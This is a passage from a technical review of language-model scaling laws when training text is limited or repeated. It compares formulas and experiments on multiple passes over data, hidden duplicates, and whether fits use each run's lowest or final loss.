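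If each model is instead trained for its best measured number of passes, loss falls steadily with size, with a slope of 0.019. The joint law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 gives 0.020 for the same sizes and one billion tokens. Over the full range from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, the measured slope is 0.032 and the joint law gives 0.033. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since the corpus, optimiser and schedule all differ. But it is good evidence that the 2020 formula describes the flattening caused by limited text reasonably well, as long as the larger models are not trained for too many passes.

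Chai and Xiong drew a stronger conclusion from the grid, that a fixed amount of text limits the useful size of a model. For one billion unique tokens, their fitted formulas predict the lowest loss at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, and within the grid any further compute raises the loss. The limit does not hold outside the grid, because in the table the loss at four passes keeps falling up to 2 billion parameters. Chai and Xiong acknowledge that further gains would come from larger models trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues also recommend larger models and fewer passes in that range.

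### Text that grows with the model

If U grows in proportion to N, z hardly changes with size. Chai and Xiong trained seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. On code from GitHub, it drifted down from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew.

In their third design, Chai and Xiong fixed the training length at 20 tokens per parameter. For a fully repeated corpus, z is then R × (R − 1) divided by the number of training tokens per parameter, so it does not depend on model size. They drew half of each run's tokens from a subset that the model saw eight times, and the rest from fresh text. As model size grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the increase in loss from this repetition fell from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte on web text and from 0.034 to 0.027 on code.

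Larger models had a smaller penalty from repetition, but this is weak evidence of how well they tolerate it. Embeddings take up a smaller share of a larger model, which lowers z slightly even when the number of tokens per non-embedding parameter is fixed. Chai and Xiong calculate that this alone should reduce the penalty by 22 to 39%, and the measured reductions were 33% and 21%.

In these last two designs, repetition adds a similar amount of loss at every model size, so it acts like a slightly higher floor on the loss curve. Adding 0.03 bits per byte to a loss of 1 lowers the curve's slope by about 3%, which few sweeps could detect.

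The formula is also consistent with the report by Muennighoff and colleagues that four passes over the data appear to carry a negligible loss penalty. At 20 tokens per parameter, four passes give a z of about 0.6 and a penalty of about 0.012 bits per byte.

### The 2020 runs in the same formula

The original scaling-law runs used the same corpus for every model size, so their excess loss should rise with N. A model with one billion parameters that made about six passes over 22 billion tokens has z = 5 × 1/22, or 0.23, and an excess loss of about 0.004 bits per byte. At WebText2's 4.2 or so bytes per token, this is about 0.01 nats per token, or half a percent of the model's loss.

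An increase in loss of that size at the top of the range would flatten a line from one million to one billion parameters by less than 0.001 and lower the local slope at one billion by about 0.006. These figures are only illustrative. The number of passes and the 131 training tokens per parameter fall within the grid, but the model is almost three times larger than any in it, and Kaplan and colleagues used dropout and a different optimiser.

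The joint law's penalty for the same model is about 0.05 nats, four times the z formula's. Part of the gap arises because the joint law compares the model with one that has converged on unlimited text, whereas the z formula compares it with a run on 131 billion fresh tokens. But the 2020 runs were long, so the baselines probably don't explain a fourfold difference, and the two formulas seem to give different estimates of how much a mild shortage of text matters.

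The sweeps on one billion tokens also suggest why nobody saw overfitting in 2020. Chai and Xiong's 59-million-parameter model had 17 unique training tokens per parameter and showed no clear upturn in held-out loss by 64 passes over the data. The largest model in the 2020 study had about 15 tokens per parameter and was trained for only six passes.

### Equal counts, unequal losses

Two runs with the same N, U and R can end with different losses if they train on the tokens in different orders. Chai and Xiong tested this with models of 59 to 511 million parameters, using the same tokens in every run. Reshuffling the shards (the files that hold the corpus) at each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each shard several times in a row before moving to the next raised it by up to 0.46.

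For the 511-million-parameter model after eight passes, the consecutive order also cut the gap between the loss on seen and unseen text from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte, but it raised the loss on unseen text. Su and colleagues propose using this gap to judge whether there is enough data, which here would have meant choosing the worse run.

Kinds of text also differ in how many times a model can train on them before it overfits. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. After 16 passes, the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. If a corpus mixes the two, the model can overfit the code while the total loss shows no sign of overfitting.

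### Duplicates inside the corpus

The value of U is uncertain. Developers remove duplicates before training, but their filters miss some copies, so a corpus can contain less distinct text than its token count implies. A run that makes one pass over its corpus therefore nominally meets the no-reuse condition but can still repeat text.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, studied this at Anthropic by deliberately repeating a small subset of the training data. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90% of these were unique and 10% came from the repeated subset. The number of copies varied between runs, but the repeated share stayed at 10%, so more copies meant a smaller subset.

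Repeated text did the most damage at an intermediate number of copies. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1% of the data about 100 times ended with nearly the loss of a 340-million-parameter model trained on unique text. Far fewer or far more copies did much less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues hypothesise that memorising the subset lowers the average training loss. In their rough numbers, a model of 800 million parameters has a loss of 2.0 nats and one of 400 million has 2.2. If memorising the repeated tenth brings its loss to zero but uses up half the larger model's capacity, the loss on the other nine tenths rises to 2.2. The average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0, but the model is much worse on all other text. With few copies, the subset is too large to memorise and the model doesn't see it often enough. With very many copies, the subset is so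 small that memorising it takes little capacity. This hypothesis fits the results.

With 122 copies of the repeated text, loss followed a power law in model size up to about 100 million parameters, but larger models had higher loss than that power law would give. If repetition does not harm a model of 100 million parameters but makes one of 800 million perform like one of 400 million, an eightfold increase in size brings only a fourfold increase in effective size. The apparent exponent over that range then falls by a third, for example from 0.076 to 0.051.

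With 1,220 copies, the curve bent the other way. Models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, but a one-billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. Going from 100 million to one billion parameters therefore multiplies effective size by 14.5 instead of 10, which raises the apparent exponent by 16%, from 0.076 to 0.088. Hidden repetition can make a slope too shallow or too steep, depending on the number of copies and the range of sizes.

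Training every model on 100 billion tokens gave the small models far more training per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training length proportional to model size. They trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters, including embeddings, on a deduplicated educational web corpus. The standard length was 20 tokens per parameter, and they also tried lengths from 5 to 80. Repeated text again made up 10% of the training data, with up to 20,000 copies.

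In each sweep, loss again peaked at an intermediate number of copies, with peaks 1.0 to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. The number of copies that gave the highest loss fell almost in inverse proportion to model size N, as N^−0.96. It was about 1,400 for the smallest model, with a repeated subset of about 50,000 tokens, and about 155 for the largest, with a subset of 4.5 million. Training length barely affected this number.

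Chudnovsky and colleagues also expressed the damage as wasted compute. They fitted a curve of loss against compute to the runs without repetition, then calculated how much compute a run without repetition would need to match the loss of each damaged run. At the most damaging number of copies, the waste grew from 19% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a few percent more loss corresponds to wasting a third of the compute. The exact percentages are uncertain because the curve has three constants fitted to six runs, and each setting was run only once.

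In a real corpus, the number of copies of a document doesn't change with model size. About 150 copies is far below the most harmful number for a 34-million-parameter model and almost exactly the most harmful number for a 344-million-parameter one. If a tenth of the tokens came from documents repeated that often, the loss curve in a sweep over those sizes would bend upward at the large end. With 1,400 copies, the repetition would harm the small models most, and the curve would probably be too steep.

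If the fit is extended to larger models, the most harmful number of copies falls to two at around 30 billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues similarly extrapolated that repeating data just twice would harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If so, the duplicates that ordinary deduplication misses would matter a great deal at that scale. But the largest model in the newer study is almost 100 times smaller than a 30-billion-parameter model, and Chudnovsky and colleagues advise against using the fit for exact predictions at 30 billion. Chai and Xiong, who repeated subsets up to 32 times in 45-million-parameter models, found about a quarter of the harm that their full-corpus formula would give.

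The intermediate peak is not specific to transformers. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced it in a linear regression given only some of the relevant features. The missing features act as noise, which averages out over independent examples. Copies of the same example share the same noise, so it doesn't average out, and the regression fits it as if it were a pattern in the features it was given.

### Duplicates that depend on the model

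Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning but different words, such as a text and its translation, become duplicates only for models capable enough to recognise the shared meaning. For 1,000 web documents, they compared the direction in which each document would shift a model's parameters with the direction for an altered copy, such as a translation or a version with words missing. In small models, the direction depended largely on superficial features such as language and capitalisation. As models became more capable, a document and its translation shifted the parameters in increasingly similar directions.

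Larger corpora also contain more near-duplicates than we would expect from smaller ones. Kazdan and colleagues converted 192 million documents from the same deduplicated corpus into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, this distance shrank as a power of the sample size, but beyond about 10 million it shrank much faster. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, the departure from the power law came at about a tenth of that size.

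In one experiment, models of 34 to 344 million parameters were trained on documents drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The smaller models followed a normal scaling curve even with small pools, but the larger ones showed a rapidly growing loss penalty. A developer who fits a line to small test models and extends it would therefore predict too low a loss for the main run, and the error would not show up in the small runs.

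Kazdan and colleagues describe the fractional increase in loss with the formula

a × C^β / K^γ

Here C is compute, K is the number of distinct documents, and a, β and γ are fitted constants, with γ close to 1. The formula predicted the losses in these experiments with an average error of 0.77%. Estimating K from the similarity between documents, instead of using its true value, raised the error only to 0.90%, so the method is practical for real corpora, where K is unknown. However, the calculation used the measured loss of a matching run on nearly unlimited text. For an untrained model, a forecaster would first have to extrapolate that loss, so the correction still depends on the infinite-data exponent.

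This formula also differs from the one in z. With the number of processed tokens fixed and many passes over the text, z grows roughly as 1/U², so halving the text about quadruples the excess loss, whereas with this formula halving the pool about doubles it. The two groups used different text and recipes, and neither has tested its formula on the other's runs.

Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies in these training runs in place of documents with the same meaning, because they could not afford to train models large enough to treat such documents as duplicates. They describe exact copies as a worst case. The runs therefore give direct evidence about exact repetition, and the link to translations and paraphrases rests on the gradient measurements.

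If the link holds, U differs between models in a sweep, even when they all train on the same text. Suppose U, the effective number of unique tokens, fell as N^−0.1, so that it was about a fifth lower for a model ten times larger. Under the 2020 joint law with 22 billion tokens, the slope would then be 0.060 instead of 0.062 at one billion parameters, and 0.028 instead of 0.033 at 10 billion. The rate of N^−0.1 is an assumption, since no one has measured it for large models. With any such decline, even the joint law's slope could eventually become negative.

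## Lowest loss or final loss: which checkpoint is fitted

The sign of the fitted slope can also depend on whether a researcher records each run's lowest loss or its final loss, because the two differ when a model overfits.

### Three models, two curves

Suppose three models each make 16 passes over the same corpus, and a researcher measures test loss after every pass. The losses in this table are invented.

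| Parameters | Lowest loss | Pass with the lowest loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 3.50 | 16 | 3.50 |
| 200 million | 3.30 | 10 | 3.35 |
| 800 million | 3.25 | 5 | 4.10 |

Final loss plotted against model size is U-shaped. On log-log axes, its slope is 0.032 between the two smaller models and −0.146 between the two larger ones, where a positive slope means that loss falls as size grows. The lowest loss keeps falling but flattens, with slopes of 0.042 and 0.011. The smallest model has not begun to overfit, so its final loss is also its lowest. The two curves separate as models grow because larger models overfit sooner on a fixed corpus.

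The U-shape depends on the planned length of the runs. If every run had ended after five passes, the largest model would have finished at its lowest loss, and final loss might have fallen with size across all sizes. But the smaller models would not have converged, which would make the fitted line too steep.

In Chai and Xiong's sweep on one billion tokens, loss was U-shaped in model size after 16 passes, but fell steadily with size at each model's best number of passes. Loss can still rise with size even at each model's best point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, it rose between the two largest models after the researchers had tuned the number of passes.

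### Which loss each study uses

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their joint law to the lowest test loss in each run, whereas most later studies of repeated text used the final loss. Chudnovsky and colleagues evaluated each final checkpoint once and used earlier evaluations only to monitor the runs. Chai and Xiong did a separate run for each number of passes and used its final loss. They warn that comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run can give the wrong ranking of the options.

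Bryant and Liu (2026), Fu and Zhan (2026) in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, and Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* all fit the lowest loss.

| Study | Loss fitted | Can the fitted loss rise with model size? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, joint law | Lowest | No |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | Final | No |
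| Lovelace and colleagues | Final | Yes |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | Final | No law for size at fixed text |
| Chai and Xiong | Final, separate run per number of passes | Yes |
| Bryant and Liu | Lowest | Yes |
| Fu and Zhan | Lowest | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Lowest | No |

Choosing the lowest or the final loss does not determine whether the formula lets loss rise as models grow. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues write that the 2020 results show loss rising when a model has too many parameters, even with early stopping, although the 2020 joint law only lets loss level off. In their own experiments, the best of 93 models trained on 100 million unique tokens had 20 to 60 times the 7 million parameters that the 2022 law recommends for one pass over that much text, and were trained for a similarly large number of passes. Beyond that, final loss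 rose. They left the rise out of their formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

### A law that turns upward at the lowest loss

Bryant and Liu define the loss in their law as the lowest validation loss over a run's checkpoints, since a developer would stop there. The law has separate inputs for unique tokens U and processed tokens T:

L(N, U, T) = E + (L_0 − E) × h / (1 + h)

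h = a / N^α + b / T^β + c × N^γ / U^δ

The undercapacity term, a/N^α, shrinks as the model grows, and the undertraining term, b/T^β, shrinks as the run gets longer. The overfitting term, c × N^γ/U^δ, grows with the model and shrinks with unique text. L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. When h is small, the law is nearly additive, like the 2022 law. When h is large, the predicted loss approaches L_0, whereas under the 2022 law it goes to infinity.

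The overfitting term does not depend on T. This suits the lowest loss, which cannot rise as a run continues. But the term does grow with N, so a larger model can have a worse best checkpoint. If training continues for as long as it helps, the undertraining term vanishes, and h is smallest where the gain from capacity equals the harm from overfitting:

N_best = [α × a × U^δ / (γ × c)]^(1/(α+γ))

For example, we can combine the size term from the published 2022 law, an L_0 of 10.37 nats (for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), and Bryant and Liu's illustrative overfitting constants (c = 2,000, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1). With one billion unique tokens, the best model has about 370 million parameters and a loss of 2.45. A model a tenth of that size has a loss of 2.73, and one ten times larger has a loss of 2.81. With ten billion tokens, the best model has 5.8 billion parameters. These sizes are not forecasts,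 because the constants are only illustrative.

Bryant and Liu point out that the 2020 joint law contains a similar ratio, N^0.74/U. In that law, however, the harm from a larger ratio never grows fast enough to cancel the gain from a larger model.

There is direct evidence, in at least one setting, that the lowest validation loss reached during training turns upward as models grow. Bryant and Liu trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, using 10 to 60,000 unique images and averaging over ten random seeds. With all 60,000 images, networks with about 250,000 parameters reached the best validation loss.

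But the formula also assumes that loss eventually starts rising with model size. For any positive c, it predicts that an infinitely large model does no better than one that has learned nothing. This is a strong assumption, because in the solvable regression models, loss keeps falling indefinitely as size grows if the ridge penalty is well chosen. If the fitted turning point lies beyond the largest model in the grid, its location depends heavily on the formula.

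### How well it predicts

Bryant and Liu tested the law on nine grids of runs, four of their own and five published by others. One test held out the runs that used the most compute, and another held out the runs with the largest datasets. They compared the law with five alternatives: the 2022 law, the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, Farseer, and two general-purpose curves. The table gives the median error in the logarithm of the loss, where 0.05 means the predicted loss is off by roughly 5%.

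| Grid of runs | Most compute, their law | Most compute, best rival | Most data, their law | Most data, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.127 | 0.295 | 0.137 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.078 | 0.121 |
| Simulated fluid flow | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.171 | 0.209 |
| TinyStories (simple short stories) | 0.183 | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| Original 2022 runs | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
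| 2023 runs on repeated text | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| Language models with up to 640 tokens per parameter | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Porian and colleagues' runs | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.081 |
| Farseer's runs | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Bryant and Liu count 16 wins in 18 comparisons, in which the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. The count is slightly high, because the errors for the largest datasets in Farseer's runs match to three decimal places. Also, on the grid with up to 640 tokens per parameter, every law has the same error in both tests, so the two tests probably held out the same runs.

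The law was narrowly beaten on the largest MNIST dataset and badly beaten on the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, where the effective-data law, Farseer and the 2022 law all did better. The TinyStories result is especially important because this is the only one of the four experiments that trains language models, and scaling laws are mainly used to predict high-compute runs from low-compute ones.

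The new law's wins on published language grids are weak evidence about which checkpoint to fit, because only the 2023 runs repeat text. When a model sees its text only once, the lowest and final losses are nearly the same. The law did win both tests on the 2023 runs, with errors of 5 to 6%.

The law has no double-descent peak near N = U, and Bryant and Liu saw none in their experiments. They suggest that recording the lowest loss so far hides the peak. If so, fitting the final losses could show a peak that fitting the lowest losses of the same runs would miss.

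### Retrieval models with parallel lines

Fu and Zhan studied dense retrieval, in which a search system turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents closest to the query. They fine-tuned BERT language models, which had been pretrained on general text, on pairs of queries and relevant passages from the MS MARCO search dataset. They used five model sizes, from 0.5 million to 86 million parameters excluding embeddings, and seven datasets of 5,000 to 320,000 pairs. They continued each of the 35 runs until evaluation loss had passed its minimum.

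The lowest loss followed a product of powers:

L = 100.3 × N^−0.161 × U^−0.206

The fitted loss floor was zero. Doubling the model size lowers the loss by about 11% for any amount of data, and doubling the data lowers it by about 13% for any model size. On log-log axes, the lines of loss against model size for different dataset sizes are therefore parallel, and less data shifts the line upward. In all the pretraining laws, by contrast, a shortage of text flattens the slope.

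This formula explained 99% of the variation in the losses, compared with 96% for an additive law. Fu and Zhan also report that it beat a law of the 2020 form, but that comparison is doubtful because their fit of the 2020 form gave a model-size exponent of about 7,000. The fitting program had evidently not found sensible constants.

When fitted to the 15 smallest configurations, the product law predicted the other 20 with an average error of 3.1% and a maximum of 7.1%. These errors rule out severe flattening but not a mild bend, since a slope lower by 0.02 between the largest model in that fit and the largest overall would change the loss by less than 4%.

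There is no bend even though the largest model has over 17,000 parameters for each pair in the smallest dataset, probably largely because the models were pretrained. U counts only the fine-tuning pairs, but a larger BERT model also has more knowledge from pretraining, and it keeps that advantage when the pairs are few. Fine-tuning also moved the parameters only slightly, which limits how much a model can memorise.

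The model also has a different task, picking the relevant passage from a set of candidates. The query largely determines the answer, so a loss floor near zero is plausible, whereas the next word of a text is much less predictable. Five model sizes are few for detecting curvature, even though they span a factor of 170.

The product law cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that a large enough model could reach zero loss from 5,000 pairs. It is good evidence about fine-tuning in this range but weak evidence about training from scratch.

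### A shallow slope on 100 million tokens

Yang and colleagues trained 18 language models from scratch, so their sweep is closer to the original scaling-law experiments. The models had 11 to 680 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and were all trained on the same 100 million tokens of FineWeb. Each run made 40 passes over these tokens with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and Yang and colleagues recorded its lowest validation loss.

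After a floor of 1.25 nats is subtracted from every loss, the remainder falls with model size as N^−0.024. A 60-fold increase in parameters lowered the full loss only from about 4.1 to 3.8 nats, a slope of about 0.016. The 2020 joint law gives 0.010 for the same sizes and amount of text. In both cases, loss falls only slightly with size when text is scarce, though the measured slope is somewhat steeper.

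The floor comes from a joint fit to 35 observations, which also included smaller corpora:

lowest loss = 1.25 + A / N^0.19 + B / U^0.19

Here the model-size exponent is 0.19, eight times 0.024, but the two values are consistent. With one corpus, the term B/U^0.19 is constant and makes up most of the loss above 1.25. Fitting all the loss above 1.25 as a single power of N gives a much smaller exponent, because the part that falls with N is small compared with that constant.

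The separate fits support this reading. When Yang and colleagues varied the corpus with the model fixed, the loss above the floor fell as U^−0.169. If both terms in the joint law share an exponent, the slopes in N (0.024) and U (0.169) must add up to that exponent at any point, and their sum is 0.193. By this measure, about an eighth of the loss above the floor came from limited model size and the rest from limited text.

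The infinite-data exponent of 0.19 is still uncertain, because the fit forces model size and amount of text to share one exponent and the losses were all more than two nats above the fitted floor. Model shape also affects the loss. At about 170 million parameters, a deep, narrow model reached 3.86 nats and a shallow, wide one 3.92. By the fitted slope, making a model about 2.6 times larger would lower its loss by the same amount.

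The lowest loss generally kept falling up to 680 million parameters, with no sign of the upturn that Bryant and Liu's law requires. The one-constant penalty that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to final losses also predicts an upturn here. Even if each model makes its best number of passes over the data, the penalty law predicts a loss of 3.59 nats at 170 million parameters and 3.76 at 680 million. The constants come from a different training recipe, so the mismatch may not mean that the formula is wrong, but it is a reason to distrust turning points that a penalty law predicts for a new set-up.

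### Where the lowest loss occurs

Larger models reached their lowest loss earlier. In the sweep by Yang and colleagues, the best stopping point fell from 21 passes to 6 as models grew, roughly as N^−0.31. Other studies found the same direction but different rates:

| Source | Best number of passes as N grows | Best number of passes as U grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, lowest checkpoint | N^−0.31 | U^−0.16 |
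| Fu and Zhan, lowest checkpoint | N^−0.51 | U^−0.08 |
| Chai and Xiong, separate runs | N^−0.51 | Not fitted separately |
| Lovelace and colleagues, one-constant law | N^−0.70 | U^0.40 |

The figures for Fu and Zhan come from their formula for the number of training steps at a given learning rate.

For text, the sources disagree about how corpus size affects the best number of passes. The penalty law implies that a larger corpus tolerates more passes, but Yang and colleagues found that the best stopping point fell from 14 passes on 10 million tokens to 9 on 100 million. The short passes over their smallest corpora may explain this. One pass over 10 million tokens takes only about 76 steps, so 14 passes amount to about 1,070 steps, compared with nearly 6,900 for nine passes over the largest corpus. If a model needs some minimum number of steps to learn anything useful, it will need more passes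 when each pass is short.

A number of passes recommended for one set-up therefore may not suit another. But all four sources imply that, in a sweep over model size, any fixed number of passes will be too many for the largest models, too few for the smallest, or both.

### What each convention costs

The lowest loss depends less than the final loss on some parts of the training recipe. Fu and Zhan trained one BERT model with learning rates that differed by a factor of 16. The learning rate changed how quickly the model reached its lowest loss but moved that loss by only 0.021 on average, about 3% of the change from varying the amount of data. They call the lowest loss "recipe-invariant", which is too strong, because well-chosen weight decay lowered it in their own experiments.

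Final loss can depend much more on the training recipe once a model overfits. Chai and Xiong compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, on a 59-million-parameter model with a fixed number of processed tokens. With fresh text, Muon had the lower loss, 1.113 bits per byte against 1.153 for AdamW. With 32 passes over a correspondingly smaller corpus, AdamW had the lower loss, 1.761 against 1.868. In another experiment, they split the text into tokens slightly differently on each pass. This raised the final loss by 0.010 bits per byte after four passes and lowered it by 0.154 after sixteen.

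Yang and colleagues' theory gives a reason for this sensitivity. They analyze a regression on random features trained with repeated passes over the same examples in a fixed order. When the number of parameters equals the number of examples and the targets contain no noise, the expected test loss eventually grows as the square root of training time, so the final loss has no limiting value. The growth comes from variation between models with different random features, so averaging the predictions of several models reduces it. In their language-model runs, averaging four models lowered the lowest loss by about 0.15 nats but hardly changed its slope with size (0.022 instead of 0.024). The theory covers a much simpler model than a transformer, and the growth stops when the numbers of parameters and examples differ.

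Finding the lowest loss requires frequent evaluation. In the sweep over model size, Yang and colleagues evaluated every 152 steps, about five times per pass, which is enough to locate a minimum at six passes. In the sweep over the amount of text, they evaluated every 76 steps, which is once per pass on their smallest corpus, so they know the best stopping point there only to the nearest pass.

The lowest loss is also slightly optimistic, because the researcher chooses the checkpoint and measures its loss on the same held-out text. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured losses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the lowest will be about 0.015 nats too low on average. The bias is probably largest for small models, which have broad minima with many near-equal checkpoints, and this makes the slope slightly too shallow. The error is small in most sweeps, but it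 matters more in the one by Yang and colleagues, where the loss fell by only about 0.3 nats in total. Chai and Xiong avoided the problem by choosing recipes and numbers of passes on one held-out set and reporting results on another.

Final loss has the advantage of matching how developers plan a run. They choose the model size, the text, the number of passes and a learning-rate schedule that ends at a chosen step, and a law for final loss predicts the result. A law for the lowest loss does not predict when to stop, so a developer needs a second formula for that. Fu and Zhan fitted one that explained 95% of the variation in the best number of steps.

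Training a separate run for each number of passes gives the best final loss without relying on checkpoints from the middle of a schedule, but it takes more compute. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 passes add up to 63 passes, about twice as many as the 32-pass run alone. Bryant and Liu used a method that took less compute for three of their four experiments. They kept the learning rate constant in one long run and, at intervals, branched off short runs in which they lowered the rate to let the model settle. Each branch gives a loss close to that of a run planned to end at that point.
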